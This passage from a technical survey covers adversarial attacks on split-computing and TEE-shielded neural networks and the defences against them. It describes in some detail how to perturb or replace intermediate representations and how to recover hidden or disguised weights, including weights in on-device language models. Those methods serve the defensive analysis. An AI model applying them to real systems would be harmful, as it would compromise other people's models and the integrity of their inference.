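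A radio attacker also has little time, because the perturbation must arrive with the signal. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot predict what the device will send. The attacker therefore trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into perturbations, to do as much damage as possible on average over many values of z. This is close to using a universal perturbation, except that the generator can produce many different perturbations.

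A relay that forwards the signal can adapt its perturbation to each message. In *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (2026), a malicious relay trains a network in advance to map the signal to a perturbation. During the attack, it runs the network once per message, with no gradient or label. Accuracy fell sharply over most of the range of channel noise tested. With less power, the attack lost most of its effect on very noisy channels, where the noise drowned out the perturbation, but it still worked on cleaner ones.

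### Representations that no picture produces

An attacker on the link can choose any z that the tail accepts, while someone who alters the input can only produce the values of z that the head computes from nearby inputs.

In the small network, changing each input by up to 0.1 can move z₁ by up to 0.3 and z₂ by up to 0.2, but not independently. Lowering z₁ by the full 0.3 leaves z₂ unchanged, and raising z₂ by the full 0.2 also raises z₁ by 0.1. An input attacker can therefore lower s only to 0, which is still class A. An attacker on the link can lower z₁ by 0.3 and raise z₂ by 0.2 at the same time, which gives z = (0.5, 1.2) and s = −0.1, which is class B.

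The difference in freedom is much greater in large networks. After the first stage of ResNet-50, z has more than five times as many numbers as the picture, so almost none of the possible values of z come from a picture. Many heads end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative number in z proves that something changed z after the head. The server can check for this with little computation, but an attacker who knows about the check can avoid negative numbers.

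Input attacks may also change z less than their effect on the answer suggests. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* found that when altered pictures fooled a ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the representations in the early and middle layers still mostly matched the original class. This is consistent with the early differences that Siddiqui and Breuel measured, because a representation can move a measurable distance without resembling another class. An attacker on the link can send a z that already resembles another class, without relying on later layers to amplify a small difference.

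### Attacks on z at different depths

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attacks on the input with attacks on z. Their 2023 paper, revised in 2025, covers VGG16, ResNet50, ResNet152 and a version of each with a bottleneck. They used ten attacks, of which four need gradients, three need scores and three need only the predicted class. They tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly, and usually split the networks after the third of five blocks.

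Attacks on z were nearly always less successful than attacks on the input with the same ε. On the ResNet152 with a bottleneck, at ε = 0.01, the average success rate was 57.49% higher on the input than on z. The next table shows how success changed with the depth of the split in two networks without a bottleneck.

| Network and attack | ε | Input | z after block 1 | z after block 3 | z after block 5 |
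|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PGD | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, PGD | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| VGG16, Square Attack | 0.015 | 98.8% | 22.1% | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| ResNet152, PGD | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, PGD | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |
| ResNet152, Square Attack | 0.015 | 94.7% | 68.8% | 21.9% | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a later split makes z more robust but requires more computation on the device. Against PGD at the larger budget, most of the added robustness appears only when the split comes after the last block, so splitting at the third block adds very little protection against an attacker who knows the tail.

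They repeated the comparison on a small network for handwritten digits, with z taken after the second of three convolutional layers. The network classified 99.42% of digits correctly without an attack.

| ε | Accuracy, input attacked | Accuracy, z attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78.64% | 88.63% |
| 0.07 | 31.59% | 67.98% |
| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% |

### Attacks on a compressed z

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of compression by narrowing the bottleneck in ResNet152. With 12 channels, the network's accuracy was 77.47%, compared with 78.31% for the original, and attacks on z succeeded less often. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.01% and the success rates of most attacks rose again. In their view, a smaller z gives the attacker less to change, but a network that classifies badly is also easier to push into an error.

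Part of the protection at 12 channels may come from how the budget is set. If every number in z may change by ε, a z with fewer numbers allows a smaller total effect on the score. The same applies to the other budget, which limits the average squared change. Going from 12 channels to three leaves a quarter of the numbers and halves the permitted length of δ. Most attacks still became more successful, so the success rates alone understate how fragile the three-channel network is.

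A further test at ε = 0.05 compared six compression methods. Three train a bottleneck in different ways, one applies JPEG compression to z, one quantises z, and one combines a bottleneck with quantisation and entropy coding. For the methods with a bottleneck, success rates were about 79% higher on the input than on z with Square Attack and 87% higher with Triangle Attack, which uses only the predicted class. For JPEG and quantisation without a bottleneck, the differences were smaller, at 55.8% and 0.25%. The protection therefore seems to come from the bottleneck and not from storing z in fewer bits.

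Zhang and colleagues left gradient attacks out of this test because several of the methods mask gradients, which can make a method look safe against plain PGD when it isn't. But both attacks they used search for perturbations in a restricted space, and both had already done badly on z in the earlier test. BPDA might have produced a different ranking.

### The information argument, step by step

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why z should be harder to attack than the input. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It has five premises:

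1. The head computes z from x alone, and processing cannot add information. So z tells us no more about the label y than x does, and the network's answer tells us no more than z does.
2. I(y; z) measures the network's robustness at the split point.
3. The distortion D is the label information that disappears between the input and the representation: D = I(y; x) − I(y; z).
4. An attack on the input turns x into x′ and produces the representation z′. An attack on the link produces z*. Both have the same distortion: I(y; x′) − I(y; z′) = I(y; x) − I(y; z*).
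5. The attacker computes x′ from x, so I(y; x′) is at most I(y; x).

Therefore, I(y; z′) is at most I(y; z*), so the link attack leaves at least as much label information as the input attack. Replacing x with an earlier layer shows that attacking a later layer also leaves at least as much label information as attacking the earlier one.

The proof depends mostly on its fourth premise. Suppose the original picture holds 3 bits of information about the label, the altered picture holds 2.5, and D is 0.5 for both attacks. The input attack then leaves 2 bits in the representation, a total loss of 1 bit, while the link attack leaves 2.5, a loss of 0.5. D does not count the information that the input attack removes from the picture itself, so assuming an equal D favours the input attack. Equal values of ε do not guarantee an equal D, so the experiments do not test the case that the proof describes.

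The second premise is also weak, because mutual information does not distinguish consistent errors from correct answers. If an attack makes a two-class network answer B for every A and A for every B, the network's accuracy is zero, but its answers still determine the true label.

In the digit test, Zhang and colleagues estimated I(y; z) in five ways, and every estimate fell as ε grew. At ε = 0.01 the estimates ranged from 1.28 to 27.88, although with ten classes I(y; z) cannot exceed about 2.3 nats. Two of the methods estimate upper limits, which can be far above the true value and still be valid. The downward trend agrees with the fall in accuracy but adds little to the accuracy results.

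A separate theorem on compression subtracts a penalty from the best achievable label information. The penalty grows with the number of values z can take and the number of classes, and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. The formula comes from a limit on the error of estimating information from a finite sample, and the proof assumes that an attack pushes the network to that limit. The formula does not contain ε, so it cannot describe how the damage grows with the attacker's budget.

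### Equal budgets in unequal units

Because z has no fixed range, its scale can change without affecting the network's answers. If we multiply W by 10 in the small network and divide the tail's weights by 10, every input keeps its original score. The representation of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (8, 10), and its score is still 0.1 · 8 − 0.05 · 10 = 0.3. But a change of ε in each number of z now lowers the score by only 0.15ε, so the class flips at ε = 2 instead of 0.2. The network therefore appears ten times as robust to changes in z, although it computes the same function.

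The opposite change, dividing W by 10 and multiplying the tail's weights by 10, makes z look weak, because a perturbation of 0.02 to z then flips the class. An attack on the input needs a perturbation of 0.1 in all three networks. A designer could therefore make z look 20 times as robust as the input, or one-fifth as robust, without changing any of the network's answers.

The same rescaling works in a real network whenever a ReLU follows a layer of weights, because ReLU(10a) equals 10 · ReLU(a). A comparison between layers at a fixed ε therefore depends on both the tail's sensitivity and the scale of z. The advantage of late splits in the tests by Zhang and colleagues may be partly due to larger values in the later layers, and this effect cannot be separated from the tail's sensitivity using their success rates.

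Studies of radio transmission often use a ratio instead. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* limits the power of the perturbation relative to the power of z, because a receiver that monitors energy would notice strong noise. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) limits pixel changes for attacks on the picture, and the ratio of the attacker's transmitted power to the signal's power for attacks on the link.

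In the small network, the squared length of z is 0.8² + 1.0² = 1.64, and that of the change (−0.2, 0.2) is 0.08, or 4.9% as much. Multiplying W by 10 raises these to 164 and 8, and the ratio is still 4.9%. A power ratio is therefore unaffected by rescaling all of z equally, but it can change if only some channels are rescaled. Measuring each number's change relative to that number's spread over many ordinary inputs corrects for this, and also stops a large constant offset from inflating the budget.

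Another option is to measure how far an input perturbation can move each number in z and use those distances as the budget. For an input budget of ε, the limits in the small network are 3ε for z₁ and 2ε for z₂. The link attacker can then lower the score by 3ε + 0.5 · 2ε = 4ε, compared with 3ε for the input attacker, so the class flips at ε = 0.075 instead of 0.1. On this scale z is easier to attack than the input, which reverses the ranking at equal ε. In any network, z will be at least as easy to attack as the input if both attackers find their best perturbation, because the link attacker can make every change to z that the input attacker can cause, plus others.

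The results of Zhang and colleagues are more reliable within a single layer of a single network, where the units stay the same. At the third block of VGG16, PGD's success rate rose from 22.3% to 93.5% as the budget rose from 0.003 to 0.015, while Square Attack reached only 20.0%. An attacker on the link therefore gains a large advantage from knowing the tail. The figures also show that z has no natural protection against bounded changes at a common split point.

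### AdVAR-DNN

Nobody looks at z, so an attacker who can rewrite a message has no obvious reason to keep the change small. But the server might reject unusual values or low-confidence answers, so the attack in *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) replaces z with another representation that looks ordinary.

The attacker sits between a trusted device and a trusted server on an unencrypted link, and can read and rewrite z. They do not know the picture, the network or the split point. Yousefi and colleagues do not cover how the attacker gets into that position. The attack runs as follows:

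1. Record many intermediate representations.
2. Group them by similarity, to separate those that come from different networks or split points.
3. Train a variational autoencoder on one group. Its encoder compresses z to a short code, 32 numbers in one example, and its decoder rebuilds z from the code. Training also arranges the codes so that points between them decode to plausible representations.
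4. Encode the intercepted z as c₀ and choose another code, c₁, from the learned ones.
5. Mix the two as (1 − α)c₀ + αc₁, decode the mixture, and send the result to the server.

The server receives a reconstruction of the original z when α is 0, and data with nothing of the original left in it when α is 1. Grouping worked well for networks and layers. On a scale where 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap, VGG19 and MobileNet scored 0.881, and two layers of VGG19 scored 0.763. The image classes scored only about 0.25, so an attacker has no easy way to choose which wrong answer the server will give.

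Yousefi and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-100, training a separate autoencoder for each split point.

| Network and split layer | Accuracy without autoencoder | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.06% | 42.45% |
| VGG19, layer 18 | 82.2% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 77.97% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
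| AlexNet, layer 10 | 77.97% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

The control, the α = 0 column, shows that poor reconstruction alone did much of the damage. On MobileNet at layer 20, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 2.0% before the attacker mixed in another code. The clearest evidence that the attack works is VGG19 at layer 20, where the reconstruction kept accuracy at 78% and the replacement reduced it to zero. The result for layer 16 is hard to explain, since with 100 classes, a replacement that contains nothing of the original should be classified correctly only about 1% of the time.

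*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, lists success rates of 83.33%, 76.89% and 97.12% at zero attack strength (α = 0) for the earliest splits of AlexNet, VGG19 and MobileNet. These rates equal the shares of normal accuracy lost to reconstruction alone, so a success rate from this attack means little without the α = 0 result for comparison.

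At full strength, VGG19's confidence in its wrong answers was about 99% at layer 20, so a server that rejects uncertain answers would not reject them. MobileNet's confidence was low, which would make the attack easier to detect. The autoencoders were trained on 50,000 representations, but training on about 2,000 worked nearly as well. An attacker could also skip the autoencoder and replay a representation recorded earlier. With 100 equally common classes, the replayed representation would belong to a different class 99% of the time, and the server would receive genuine data.

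Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are more vulnerable, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust. The two groups tested different kinds of attack. The attacker in the Zhang tests may change each number only slightly, whereas the AdVAR-DNN attacker may change everything as long as the result looks normal. The AdVAR-DNN autoencoder also imitates deep representations better than shallow ones. A designer cannot choose a safe split point from either result alone.

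### Detecting altered representations

Yousefi and Debroy tried to detect this attack with a second autoencoder on the server's side, trained only on genuine representations. The detector flags a message if this autoencoder reconstructs it badly or gives it an unusual code. On a clean link, one version of the detector was right 96.9% of the time and flagged 0.4% of genuine messages. When they added bursts of interference, false alarms rose to 30.1%.

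Noise affects such a detector long before it affects the classifier. Interference that they call severe lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. They added a measure based on medians to distinguish attacks from noise, because a few badly damaged numbers hardly change a median. With this measure, the detector at layer 20 of VGG19 was right 84% to 88% of the time under moderate noise but only 55% to 65% under extreme noise. The attacker did not know about the detector, so these figures do not cover adaptive attacks.

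Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, classify whether an attacker or a hardware fault caused a known corruption of z. Their best classifier was right 93.91% of the time. They suggest running the whole network in the cloud after a fault, and encrypting the wireless channel or moving a small network onto the device after an attack. In their simulation, however, the attacker alters the picture, runs it through the genuine head and checks the server's answer. Encrypting the channel would not stop that attack, because z is already corrupted when it reaches the link.

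### What link protection prevents

A message authentication code detects changes to z, even when the changes are small or the new values look normal. The device and the server share a secret key. The device uses the key to compute a short tag from z and sends the tag with z. The server recomputes the tag from the z it receives and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for an altered z.

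Besides z, the tag has to cover a message number that the server accepts only once, or an attacker could resend an old message with its valid tag. If the split point changes between messages, the tag should cover that too, or an attacker could make the server start at the wrong layer. Encryption alone is not enough, because some forms let an attacker flip chosen bits without reading them. Authenticated encryption hides z and detects changes, so it also stops an outsider from collecting the recordings that AdVAR-DNN needs.

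Yousefi and Debroy argue that conventional security methods are too demanding for small devices, but their examples are fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, which allow calculation on hidden data. Checking that a message is unchanged takes far less computation. Their own detector takes about 13 milliseconds per message on a server with a graphics card, even for the smaller VGG19 representations.

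Analogue transmission is harder to protect. A digital link can correct errors and recover the exact bits, but the semantic communication systems above send z as a signal that arrives slightly changed every time, so an ordinary tag would never match. Such a system needs either a digital channel for z or a check that tolerates noise, which would also let some attacks through.

Authentication also does not stop an attacker who holds the key. The owner of a compromised phone can send any z with a valid tag, and so can malware that runs between the head and the code that computes the tag. An altered picture also produces a z with a valid tag. In split learning, the server in SLADV is a legitimate participant, so its manipulated gradients would arrive with valid tags. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* lists the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training as a weakness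 of split learning. An attacker who cannot forge messages can still block them, so a device that depends on the server needs a smaller network of its own to fall back on.

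## Defences that hide part of the network

Message authentication keeps outsiders from altering z, but a device's owner already holds the network and can compute gradients on it. To prevent this, a designer can put some layers in a TEE, or on an analogue device whose weights nobody knows. The attacker then lacks one factor of the input gradient. The strength of this defence depends on how easily the attacker can find a substitute for that factor.

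### Pelta: a shield for the first layers

In federated learning, a server sends the same network to many clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server combines the results. A dishonest client can use its copy to design, for example, a sticker for a road sign that may make other clients' copies misread the sign. Queyrut and colleagues designed Pelta in 2023 to hide the input gradient from such a client. Pelta uses TrustZone, a trusted execution environment (TEE) found in Arm processors, which in some devices offers at most 30 MB of memory. Large transformers often need more than 500 MB, so only a small part of such a network fits.

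Pelta always hides the layers nearest the input. Take a network of three layers with Jacobians J₁, J₂ and J₃, where u₃ is the output of the third:

∂L/∂x = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · J₃ᵀ · ∂L/∂u₃.

If the TEE hides only the second layer, it has to pass the product J₂ᵀ · J₃ᵀ · ∂L/∂u₃ to the first layer, which needs it for training. The attacker reads the product from ordinary memory and multiplies it by J₁ᵀ. If the TEE hides the first layer, no trainable layer is closer to the input, so the result of the last multiplication never has to leave the TEE. The attacker has only the gradient at the first layer's output, and that gradient has a different shape from the image.

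This argument applies during training. A device that only classifies pictures doesn't have to pass gradients to any layer, so hiding the weights of a middle layer would also remove a factor.

For each hidden layer, the TEE stores the derivatives as well as the input, weights, biases and outputs, which an attacker could use to recompute the derivatives. In a vision transformer (ViT), the hidden part cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by a matrix E and adds values that mark its position. In BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, the hidden part is the first convolution and the padding after it.

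| Network | TEE memory | Share of the network hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 15.16 MB | 1.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.97 MB | 3.61% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 65.20 KB | 0.0045% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 322.14 KB | 0.0092% |

Queyrut and colleagues calculated these memory costs from the sizes of the stored values. They left the effect on training speed to later work.

### Pelta's test results

The tests used 1,000 correctly classified pictures each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Queyrut and colleagues ran five gradient attacks on single networks, including FGSM, PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The budget was 0.031 on the CIFAR sets and 0.062 on ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the six networks tested on CIFAR-10.

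| Network | PGD, no shield | FGSM, shield | PGD, shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 75.6% | 81.3% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-164 | 0.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 90.9% | 74.1% | 57.3% |

Without the shield, APGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0%. With it, the transformers did much better than the convolutional networks. Queyrut and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the layers that the shield hides. A convolution keeps the layout of the picture, so the gradient at its output still shows roughly which areas matter, whereas a transformer's first step turns each patch into a list of numbers that doesn't keep the patch's layout. They suggest hiding more layers in convolutional networks.

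FGSM beat PGD on four of the six shielded networks, which is suspicious because many small steps normally do at least as well as one large one. PGD's settings probably contributed. It took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to 0.031, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all 20 steps move it the same way. If each step had a random sign, a pixel would typically end up only about 0.007 from its starting value. FGSM always uses the full budget. Some of the shielded networks' accuracy under PGD may therefore be due to smaller perturbations.

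Queyrut and colleagues also tested an ensemble of a ViT and a BiT, in which the system picks one of the two at random for each picture. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, a shorter first version of the work, had tested only this arrangement. A perturbation made for a transformer rarely fools a convolutional network, so the attacker used the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which follows a weighted sum of both networks' gradients. On CIFAR-10 it left these accuracies:

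| Shielded network | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R101x3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Shielding only the ViT reduced the BiT's accuracy under attack from 25.2% to 0.3%. The attack no longer had to balance useful gradients from both networks, so it could use the whole perturbation to fool the BiT. A partly shielded ensemble therefore still fails on about half of the images.

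With both networks shielded, the attack on CIFAR-10 did little better than random noise, under which the ensemble's accuracy was 98.9%. The shield was weaker on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the BiT's accuracy was 82.2% and 76.2%, compared with 98.3% and 100% under random noise, so the attacker's gradient still carried some useful information.

### A weak stand-in for the hidden layers

In all of these tests, the attacker used a very weak form of BPDA, replacing the hidden layers with a transposed convolution whose weights were random and never trained. This operation enlarges the visible gradient to the size of the picture.

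Suppose the TEE hides W in the small network, and the attacker knows only that the tail's gradient is (1, −0.5). If the attacker uses a random matrix in place of W, with entries equally likely to be positive or negative, both signs of the input gradient are correct only a quarter of the time.

The attacker can do better by observing the TEE's outputs, since three inputs are enough to recover the hidden layer exactly. The input (0.6, 0.4) produces z = (0.8, 1.0), (0.7, 0.4) produces (1.0, 1.1), and (0.6, 0.5) produces (0.7, 1.1). Subtracting the first output from the other two and dividing by 0.1 gives (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the columns of W.

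The same method should work on the ViT. Pelta's design lists the hidden layers' outputs among the values to protect, but the last of those outputs must leave the TEE because the first visible layer takes it as input. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, so E has 768 rows. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches, which all pass through the same E. The attacker runs one plain picture, then runs copies with one value changed in each patch, using a different value for every patch. Each altered patch reveals one row of E, so four altered pictures reveal the whole matrix.

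Queyrut and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot recover the hidden values with certainty, because Pelta hides either two trained steps in a row or a step that cannot be inverted. In the ViT, however, the two steps are a multiplication and an addition, and subtracting one output from another removes the addition. The BiT's hidden part also acts as a fixed linear filter at classification time. The ResNets' hidden part ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the attacker would need more pictures.

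They respond to BPDA by arguing that the attacker has limited time and knowledge. The server soon replaces the network with a new version, and they assume the attacker knows nothing about the weights of the first layers. They add that training a stand-in becomes harder as the hidden part grows, and could eventually take as many resources as the federation has. These arguments are stronger for a large hidden part than for 1.34% of a ViT, whose first step an attacker might copy with five pictures.

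The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the first layers also fails if they come from a public pre-trained model, as is common when clients fine-tune a large transformer. An attacker can download that model and use its first layers as the stand-in. Fine-tuning may have changed the real layers a little, but a sign attack tolerates some errors. Queyrut and colleagues leave this attack to future work and suggest that the defender train its own first layers. They claim no protection against query attacks.

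### Rebuilding a network from its visible part

Research on model theft gives a better idea of what a public model is worth to the attacker. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five ways of dividing a network between a TEE and an unprotected graphics processor. (They are not the group whose attacks on z the previous section described.) The attacker built a copy of the network in four steps:

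1. Work out the architecture from the visible layers and the network's answers.
2. Download a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. Replace its weights with the real ones wherever the device exposes them.
4. Train the result on pictures that the real network has labelled, using fewer than 1% as many pictures as the original training set.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues then made PGD perturbations on the copy, with a budget of 0.03 and seven steps, and tested them on the original. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

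| Hidden in the TEE | Accuracy of the copy | Perturbations that fooled the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 100% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 100% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | No usable figure |
| Largest 1% of weights, ReLU layers (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| ReLU layers, with other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 100% |
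| Everything | 19.9% | 9.1% |

The paper's attack success figures for Serdab, the arrangement closest to Pelta, are identical to its figures for agreement between the copy and the original, apparently by mistake. The copy's accuracy of 93.9% still suggests that a public model can replace four missing early layers well.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues hid more and more of a network's early layers until PGD was no more successful than against a fully hidden network. They tested five networks on four data sets. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the TEE had to run the entire network, and in the other three it had to do 56% or 76% of the computation. Hiding less may still reduce the attack's success, but these results make it doubtful that Pelta's small shield would withstand an attacker with a suitable public model.

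Hiding the last layer gave even less protection. Across all 20 combinations, at least 95% of the perturbations fooled the original. This agrees with the earlier finding that a private tail on a public encoder is a weak defence.

The other schemes gave erratic results. When Magnitude protected ResNet34, only 6.3% of perturbations worked on CIFAR-10, but 98.4% worked on CIFAR-100. The attacker's copy was poor on CIFAR-10, with 14.3% accuracy, and good on CIFAR-100, with 74.7%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found no way to predict how much of a network to hide without testing each network on each dataset.

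### Separating the private weights before training

Zhang, Gong and colleagues attribute the problem to training the whole network on private data before dividing it. Every layer then contains some of what the network learned from that data, including the layers the attacker can see. Their scheme, TEESlice, divides the network before training. It attaches small private slices to a public model and trains only the slices, which run in the TEE. The public model stays unchanged on the graphics processor.

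On ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy of a TEESlice network was 31.4% accurate, and 15.0% of the perturbations made with the copy fooled the original. With CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 26.0%, the same as for a fully hidden network. The hidden slices accounted for 0.27% to 12.48% of the computation. In the later *TEESlice* (2024), copies were on average 1.32 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden network, compared with 3.85 times for the best earlier scheme.

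These tests measured attacks through a copy of the whole network. TEESlice deliberately exposes a complete public model, and Rossolini's head-only attacks, described earlier, worked by disturbing the representation without any copy of the hidden tail. The low transfer rates therefore don't show that a TEESlice network would withstand a head-only attack.

### Disguised weights

A TEE runs large matrix multiplications slowly, so many schemes disguise the weights, run the multiplications on the graphics processor, and use the TEE to recover the real results. ShadowNet, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues attacked, adds random masks to a layer's filters, then shuffles the masked filters together with the masks themselves. It uses only one mask for every five filters.

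The attacker subtracts every column from every other. If one column is a filter plus a mask and the other is the same mask, the difference is the filter. If two filters share a mask, subtracting them also cancels the mask. The masks vary about 100 times as much as the real weights, so a small variance in the difference shows that a mask has cancelled. To undo the shuffling, the attacker compares each recovered filter with those in the same layer of the public model and gives it the position of the closest match. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place.

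Later schemes mostly protect large language models. They are designed to prevent theft, but an attacker who recovers a layer's weights also gets its exact Jacobian. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes two attacks that again rely on public models. ArrowMatch undoes shuffling and scaling by matching the disguised columns to those of a public model. LoRO uses the statistical similarity between the private and public weights, and it also works on schemes that add a sparse mask.

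To counter ArrowMatch, ArrowCloak adds multiples of a shared mask vector to the weight columns before shuffling them, so that they no longer point in the same directions as the public ones. According to *Amulet* (2025), the network then takes about 1.5 times as long to run as it does with an earlier disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) broke ArrowCloak by using low-rank structure in the disguised weights. The attack probably exploits the fact that adding multiples of a single vector to every column is a rank-one change to the weight matrix.

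A disguise can also fail when its secret values are reused. Some systems prepare a fixed set of these values in advance to save time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, exploited the reuse to recover both the shuffling and the weights. Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, took about six minutes, and the attack also worked on models with 405 billion.

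A second attack by Saini and colleagues bypassed the checks that systems such as SOTER use to detect false results from the graphics processor. The device's owner could then alter an intermediate representation without the TEE detecting the change. Making the change requires no gradient through the hidden layers.

Newer designs are meant to close these gaps. *Understanding the Security Boundary* describes the common disguises in a single algebraic form, derives an attack on the whole family, and adds two new operations intended to stop it. *TensorShield* (2025) hides the blocks of weights it identifies as critical, at any depth. On more complex data sets, it protected against theft better than hiding only the first or last layers did, and it ran nearly as fast.

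### An optical layer with unknown weights

A public model helps the attacker only if its weights resemble the hidden ones. It does not help against the optical layer described earlier, because that layer's weights are random. Cappelli and colleagues replaced the second of VGG-16's three fully connected layers with this optical layer. It converts its input to a vector x of zeros and ones and computes |Ux|², where U is the unknown matrix.

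They trained the layers below the device with direct feedback alignment (DFA). In ordinary backpropagation, a layer receives the gradient from the layer above it, multiplied by the transpose of that layer's weights. DFA instead sends the layer

B · e,

where e is the error at the network's output (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) and B is a fixed random matrix. Training works because the forward weights gradually adjust until this signal points roughly the same way as the true gradient. DFA does not train convolutional layers well, so Cappelli and colleagues sent the signal only to the fully connected layer just below the device. Ordinary backpropagation carried it from there to the convolutions.

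An attacker can use the same signal to run PGD. Cappelli and colleagues also tried BPDA, replacing the conversion to zeros and ones with a smooth curve and U with another random matrix. Its perturbations were no better than those from DFA. Across the budgets tested, the network with the optical layer was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary VGG-16. The comparison favours the optical layer, because the attacker had exact gradients for the ordinary network but only rough substitutes for the optical one.

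Query attacks give a fairer comparison because they need no gradient from either network. With 15,000 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 8/256, the strongest one succeeded on 100% of pictures in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the network had no optical layer. With the optical layer, its success rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. These tests used a simulation of the optical device.

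The secrecy of U cannot explain this improvement, since a query attacker doesn't use U. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the components separately, converting values to zeros and ones lowered the success rate of the strongest query attack by 20 points. The random projection had almost no effect alone, but the two together lowered the success rate by 40 points. Training with DFA produced resistance to transferred perturbations even without the optical layer, and adding the layer slightly reduced that resistance.

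### ROPUST

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the optical layer to networks that were already robust. They took nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from a public collection, froze the convolutional layers, and replaced the final classifier with a module containing the optical layer. Training the module with DFA took as little as ten minutes. Robust accuracy against AutoAttack rose for all nine networks, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell noticeably for only one.

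AutoAttack had to use BPDA with a random matrix in place of the transpose of U, so the rise in robust accuracy is partly due to the attacker not knowing U. In simulation, robust accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew U, and also when the module was trained with backpropagation instead of DFA. The gain against Square Attack, which needs no gradient, did not come from the device. Retraining an ordinary classifier on clean images produced the same gain, for reasons that remain unexplained.

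Whether the defence holds therefore depends on how well an attacker can recover U. As noted earlier, recovering a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs took 72 minutes for an error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%. The matrices in the PGD tests and in ROPUST had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Recovery time grows in proportion to the number of outputs and slightly faster than the number of inputs, so recovering these smaller matrices would take about 12 seconds for an error of 32% and about three minutes for 8%, plus any fixed overheads. The operator can change the matrix and retrain the classifier, but at this size would have to do so very often to replace the matrix before an attacker recovers it.

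The first study did not use a recovered matrix in an attack. ROPUST did so only in simulation, with a matrix that mixed the real one with random numbers:

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R.

Here R is a random matrix, and α runs from 0, where the attacker knows nothing, to 1, where they know U exactly. The researchers also varied the share of columns the mixture applied to. Robust accuracy dropped abruptly once the attacker had even crude knowledge of U. The researchers then estimated how much of U a leading recovery algorithm would reveal. With that much knowledge, the attack removed only part of the robustness the device had added.

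They attribute this to the algorithm, which searches for a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs. Such a matrix can differ greatly from U. For example, the rows (1, i) and (i, −1), where i is the square root of −1, differ in both positions, but for real inputs both give |Ux|² = x₁² + x₂² and therefore the same derivatives, 2x₁ and 2x₂.

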